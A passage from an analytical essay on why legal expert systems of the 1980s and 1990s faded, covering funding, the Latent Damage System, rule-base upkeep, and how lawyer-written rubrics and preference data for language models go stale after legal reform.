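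Leith adds that fear of liability discouraged companies from selling legal advice programs to the public, but he cites no lawsuit. Lawyers could also see a risk in not using such a program. Slaw's *R.I.P. Van Winkle* (2014) recalls a 1987 article about SAL, a program that put a dollar value on asbestos claims. The article suggested that a lawyer who settled for less than SAL's figure might face a malpractice suit. Both effects are plausible, but there is no good evidence of how large either was.

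Law firms had a simpler, financial reason not to build expert systems. In Prism Legal's *Automating Legal Advice*, a consultant who built legal expert systems around the end of the 1990s asks why lawyers would give up billable hours to build one. If a program cuts a ten-hour job to one hour, a firm that charges by the hour loses nine hours' fees. A firm that charges a fixed price keeps the saving, but it has to pay for the program first.

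The programs were also awkward to use. According to Slaw, Susskind complained in 1986 that users couldn't instruct the prototypes in ordinary language and that developers had neglected to connect them to existing legal databases. Language models have largely removed the first problem and can be connected to a database, so some causes of the old lack of demand no longer apply.

### Alvey's money

In the 1980s the Alvey programme, a British government scheme for advanced information technology, funded a lot of expert systems research. Leith puts the programme's cost at £200 million of public money, roughly £500 million in 2009 prices, plus almost as much from industry. He argues that applicants had to use approved techniques, above all logic programming, so academics seeking grants built what the funders liked rather than what lawyers wanted. In his view, this also left too little support for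 work that lawyers could have used, such as legal search engines and citation systems.

Public money can sustain research in a field that has no customers, but the £200 million paid for the whole Alvey programme, and Leith doesn't say how much went to legal systems. Alvey's director, Brian Oakley, blamed the government for failing to encourage companies to turn the research into products. Leith answers that companies were sensible to stay away. Alvey also can't explain what happened in the United States, where the insurance industry paid for the research behind LDS and the program still had little obvious effect on practice.

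Leith was also a party to the dispute. Alvey heavily supported the Imperial College group he had criticised, and he complains that researchers who later came round to his view rarely cited him. A history in which grants propped up a bad idea favours his side. His quotations from developers are easy to check, but he gives no count of systems or users to support his claim that legal systems said to be working turn out to be unused.

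Susskind (2010), in *Legal Informatics*, from the same journal issue, instead faults lawyers for adapting too little to the opportunities that technology offered. Morris (2020), in *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, also defends rule-based programs, arguing that most objections to them fail if a program is presented as encoding only one interpretation of the law and is built with modern tools. The one remaining obstacle, on this view, is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Morris would remove it by making the tools easy enough for lawyers to write the rules themselves, much as spreadsheets let accountants work without programmers.

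Morris starts from the premise that people need far more legal help than lawyers supply. That is probably right, but the need doesn't guarantee paying customers for software. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer may not be able to pay for software either, and a lawyer who could easily afford it may already know the answer.

### The Latent Damage System

The Latent Damage System was the closest thing to a fair test of the idea. It had a willing expert, Phillip Capper, and a builder, Richard Susskind, who had just written a doctorate on AI and law. Its subject was difficult for lawyers but depended heavily on dates.

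The Latent Damage Act 1986, which Leith describes as six pages of dense legislation, sets time limits for negligence claims when the damage comes to light late. A claimant normally has six years from the damage to sue. The Act adds an alternative period of three years from when the claimant knew, or should have known, the important facts, and bars claims 15 years after the negligent act.

Suppose a buyer relies on a careless survey and buys a house with weak foundations in June 1988. The six-year period ends in June 1994. If cracks first appear in June 1995, the alternative three-year period gives the buyer until June 1998, well before the final limit in 2003. A rule base does this sort of calculation well. But if the floor was already sloping in June 1991 and a reasonable buyer would have investigated then, the three years also end in June 1994, and the claim is too late. A rule base can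 calculate that date too, but whether a reasonable buyer would have investigated is still an open-textured question.

The program also covered case law on negligence. In the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, Susskind recalls that its decision tree had over two million paths and says he thinks the program was the world's first commercial AI system for lawyers. Fenwick Elliott's *AI is about to completely change construction law* dates the first use of AI in construction law to the program's release. *Latent Damage Law*, an advertisement by the publisher, Butterworths, offered the two disks and the book for £64.50 to anyone with a suitable IBM PC, so the price was hardly prohibitive.

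Neither Leith nor Susskind says how many copies the program sold or how often lawyers used it. It was published on disk in 1988. In 1990 the House of Lords held in *Murphy v Brentwood* that a council was not liable in negligence to a homeowner whose house had lost value because of defective foundations. That ended many claims over defective buildings, so the time limits for those claims no longer mattered, though they still did for claims over careless surveys and other bad advice. To bring the program up to date, somebody would have had to revise it and get a new copy to every owner.

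So with a narrow subject and a good expert, two people could capture enough knowledge to publish. The narrowness was partly deliberate, as Morris reports that Susskind advised builders to avoid areas where experts disagreed significantly. This was sound advice, but it also reduced the number of customers, since a lawyer might meet a latent damage problem only occasionally. The obstacles and the lack of demand are therefore not entirely separate explanations, because choosing a small topic let builders avoid the obstacles but also meant that few people needed the program.

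### The same decline outside law

Expert systems in general did badly in the same years. Gaines reproduces a 1985 forecast that annual sales of expert systems would grow from $74 million that year to $810 million in 1990. That industry doesn't seem to have appeared. Teknowledge, one of the first companies in the field, had about 50 employees and annual revenue of $12 million in 2000, and its revenue had barely kept up with inflation.

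The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is a transcript of a 2018 meeting where people who had run or observed such companies discussed what went wrong. Paul Harmon, who had published a newsletter on the industry, thought there had never been enough demand, and pointed out that none had appeared in the decades since. Several founders flatly disagreed. Doug Lenat blamed tools so complicated that customers switched off the advanced features before using them, and others blamed poor chief executives.

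Brad Allen of Inference said that government money had misled the early firms. Inference was earning a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but the buyers were early adopters trying it out, who then decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that the research departments that bought these tools were cut off from the departments that ran a company's live systems. At Shell, the manager of those systems thought Feigenbaum was crazy to suggest installing one.

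Feigenbaum also recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to America. The answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Denny Brown of Teknowledge agreed that knowledge was hard to get, though he said some projects had been very valuable. One program looked for fraud and mismanagement in car dealers' accounts. Before it was finished, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The team then ran an early version on that dealer's books and found that it would have caught the problem about a year before the collapse.

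The founders were recalling their own companies some thirty years later, and a founder may prefer to blame bad management than to admit that nobody wanted the product. The session is still a useful comparison because most of these companies' customers were manufacturers, banks and the armed forces. The open texture of statutes can't explain why the programs sold to them declined along with the legal ones. Tacit knowledge can explain part of the decline, because an experienced engineer's knowledge is also hard to extract. The transcript contains little evidence that disagreements among experts did much damage.

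Some of the decline was only a change of name. Reid Smith had helped choose papers for a conference on AI applications for 30 years. At another session, published by the Computer History Museum (2020), he said that authors wrote less about expert systems because the systems were no longer new and everybody used them. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who noticed that people stop calling a technique intelligent once they understand how it works.

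### The programs that lasted

The participants in 2018 counted TurboTax, which helps Americans prepare their tax returns, among the successes. Harmon described a bigger success, "business rules" systems, which hardly anyone calls expert systems. Banks and government agencies employ people to turn their procedures and manuals into rules, which an inference engine then applies. He said Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules, and that former expert system companies supplied the software. He called this kind of knowledge very easy to capture because it was already written in a rulebook. Gaines mentions tax and building codes as other sources of such rules.

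Compliance tools are similar. Neota Logic's *Expert Systems in Legal Services*, a vendor's page, describes a program from the American law firm Littler that helped employers check whether they might owe a penalty under the Affordable Care Act. Littler offered it free on its website to attract business. One new client could be worth more than the program cost, so Littler didn't have to sell any copies.

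In all these examples, someone had already written down the rules, many people had the same question, and a permanent organisation had its own reason to pay for the answer. A tax program can spread the cost of one lawyer's work over very many returns. The user usually knows the facts, such as income or number of employees. When a word is unclear, a bank can decide, within legal limits, what it means in its own procedures.

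These conditions weaken the three obstacles and also provide customers and upkeep, so the surviving systems would look much the same whichever explanation was right.

### Why rule bases aged

Anyone who owns a rule base has to keep paying for it. Harmon estimated that even an excellent one would be out of date within a year or two if nobody maintained it. The computer maker DEC used an expert system to check the configuration of its customers' orders. Feigenbaum said that maintaining it cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars, because DEC kept changing its products. Legislatures and courts keep changing the law too, and a research grant rarely pays anyone to track those changes for ten years.

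A small change in the law can affect many parts of a rule base. In the software supplier's program, Rules 2 and 3 both depend on whether the supplier must pay the customer's losses, which the user answers by reading the contract. Suppose a new Act provides that such a promise doesn't bind a company with fewer than 50 employees unless it took legal advice before signing. The user can no longer answer from the contract alone. The condition now needs its own rules about the number of employees and the legal advice. It also needs a rule about the signing date, because the old law still applies to contracts signed before the Act.

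Rule 1 is now wrong too. It advises the supplier to negotiate a lower limit, but a supplier who hires a lawyer to negotiate has taken legal advice, which makes the promise binding. Doing nothing might be better. Somebody has to rethink all three rules because of one sentence of legislation, and a program with 500 rules might contain dozens of such connections. The section on legitimacy had a similar effect on the Nationality Act program.

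Builders could limit the damage by structuring the program like the statute, so that an amended section corresponded to a particular group of rules. Merigoux (2023), in *Scoping AI & Law Projects*, cites a 1991 warning by Sergot and others that this becomes cumbersome if the statute is badly organised, as statutes often are. This approach also doesn't help with rules that came from an expert. The lawyer who suggested Rule 3 wasn't quoting any section, so no amendment would lead maintainers to it.

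Merigoux also describes a dilemma that links upkeep to the obstacles. A program that leaves out the untidy parts of legal practice is of limited use, but adding them, with exceptions and rules of thumb for every vague term, may make the program impossible to maintain. He concludes that the field failed in practice because it tried to model everything, though he offers this as a position for debate and says his claims need more research.

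A few systems separate the explanations better than the survivors do:

| System | Knowledge it needed | Who had reason to keep paying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Damage System | mostly written law and dates | no obvious long-term customer | published, but no wider market followed |
| LDS | unstated judgment about the value of claims | insurers, who funded the research | little obvious effect on practice |
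| DEC's configuration system | technical and constantly changing | DEC | DEC paid millions to keep it current |
| Banks' business rules | already in manuals | the banks | still in use decades later |

The Latent Damage System suggests that capturing the knowledge wasn't enough. LDS suggests that having interested customers wasn't enough when the knowledge was hard to state, although the insurers had paid only for research. DEC's system shows that a program could survive a high upkeep bill if its owner valued the results. Four cases can't settle the matter, but they fit a fairly simple account in which the obstacles limited what legal programs could do and made them more expensive, and most programs then did too little for anyone to keep paying for them.

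### Preferences and rubrics after a change in the law

Expert data for language models also goes out of date. Once the invented Act has passed, the best advice to a small supplier is that the clause may not bind it at all. The old rubric gives five points for saying that the limit exceeds a year's revenue and none for mentioning the Act. A lawyer who reads the rubric can spot the problem and fix it in a few minutes.

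Across a large collection, the cost of upkeep seems manageable. Annotating *LEXRUBRIC* cost roughly $237 per question. If a reform affected 5% of its 649 questions, redoing those 32 from scratch would cost about $7,600. Someone would first have to identify the affected questions, which would be easier with dates like those Drozdov and colleagues attach to changeable questions in *Legal Research Bench*.

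Preference data is harder to repair because it contains no reasons. A lawyer who preferred an answer that recommended negotiating may have relied on the old law, or may only have found that answer clearer. A developer can search the stored answers for references to a repealed section, but the search will miss answers that relied on the old law without naming it, so someone has to judge the doubtful pairs again. However, many preferences, such as lawyers' dislike of invented court decisions, do not depend on any particular statute and will still hold after the reform.

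Correcting the data also doesn't correct a model already trained on it. The developer must retrain the model or give it the new law when it answers. Giving it the text has an advantage over the old rule bases, because nobody has to translate the Act into rules first. Lee and colleagues' model scored higher when they gave it relevant statutes and precedents.

AI tools that search legal databases before answering can still present outdated law as current. When Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial tools of this kind in 2024, one presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current American law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Models have improved greatly since then, so this example is weak evidence of how often such errors happen now. The cause is likely to persist, though, because lawyers wrote about the old test for thirty years,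 and any search will find far more about it than about its replacement.

### Who supplies the judgment now

The builders of an expert system usually knew their expert. Susskind worked with Capper, and the Split-Up team sat with Renata Alexander for thirteen hours. An AI developer now typically hires many professionals through a recruiting company. Snorkel AI supplied most of the lawyers for *JudgmentBench*. If they worked at a typical speed, each gave a few hours at most. Mercor, another such company, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025 and said it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. Scale AI and Surge AI compete for the same work. The new methods have the paying customers that legal expert systems lacked.

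Paying experts for their judgment affects which experts take part. Those who wrote criteria for *LEXRUBRIC* earned a fixed fee for each question, which rewards speed, whereas an hourly rate would reward taking longer. Either arrangement may appeal more to a lawyer with free evenings than to a partner who normally bills clients many times as much per hour. Lawyers also owe their clients confidentiality, so they can't simply upload contracts and letters from their recent work. Somebody has to invent tasks or disguise real ones, and invented tasks are unlikely to include a client's history with the other side.

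Some contractors may also have a language model do the work. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between a third and a half of the online workers they paid to summarise medical abstracts had used one. The study was small, and the workers were not lawyers, who have a professional reputation to protect. But a lawyer who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice produces a record that looks like the lawyer's own preference. To look for this, a developer could include some pairs of answers with flaws that current models are known to miss, and check whether the lawyers miss them too.

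The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied an earlier version of this problem by spending years, from the late 1980s, among people who built expert systems, mostly for medicine. She described their work in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). The builders tended to think of knowledge as something fixed in one expert's head that they could transfer to a program. They talked to experts much more than they watched them work, and their rules rarely included what experts did together or without comment. The builders were deciding what counted as knowledge, but they thought they were doing the technical job of extracting it.

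Today the designers of instructions and forms make similar decisions. Yang and colleagues ruled out ties, Chen and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no criteria, and Drozdov and colleagues left out negotiation and client counselling. Each choice is sensible but keeps part of a lawyer's judgment out of the data. A knowledge engineer sat in the room with the expert and could see them hesitate, whereas a contractor may never speak to anyone who trains the model.

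Forsythe's method would be a useful check. An observer could watch a few lawyers advise real suppliers, with the suppliers' permission, and write down everything the lawyers did that the form has no place for. For instance, a lawyer might put the contract aside and phone the owner to ask how badly the company needs this customer. If lawyers often do that, the form should let them answer that they need to know more before choosing.
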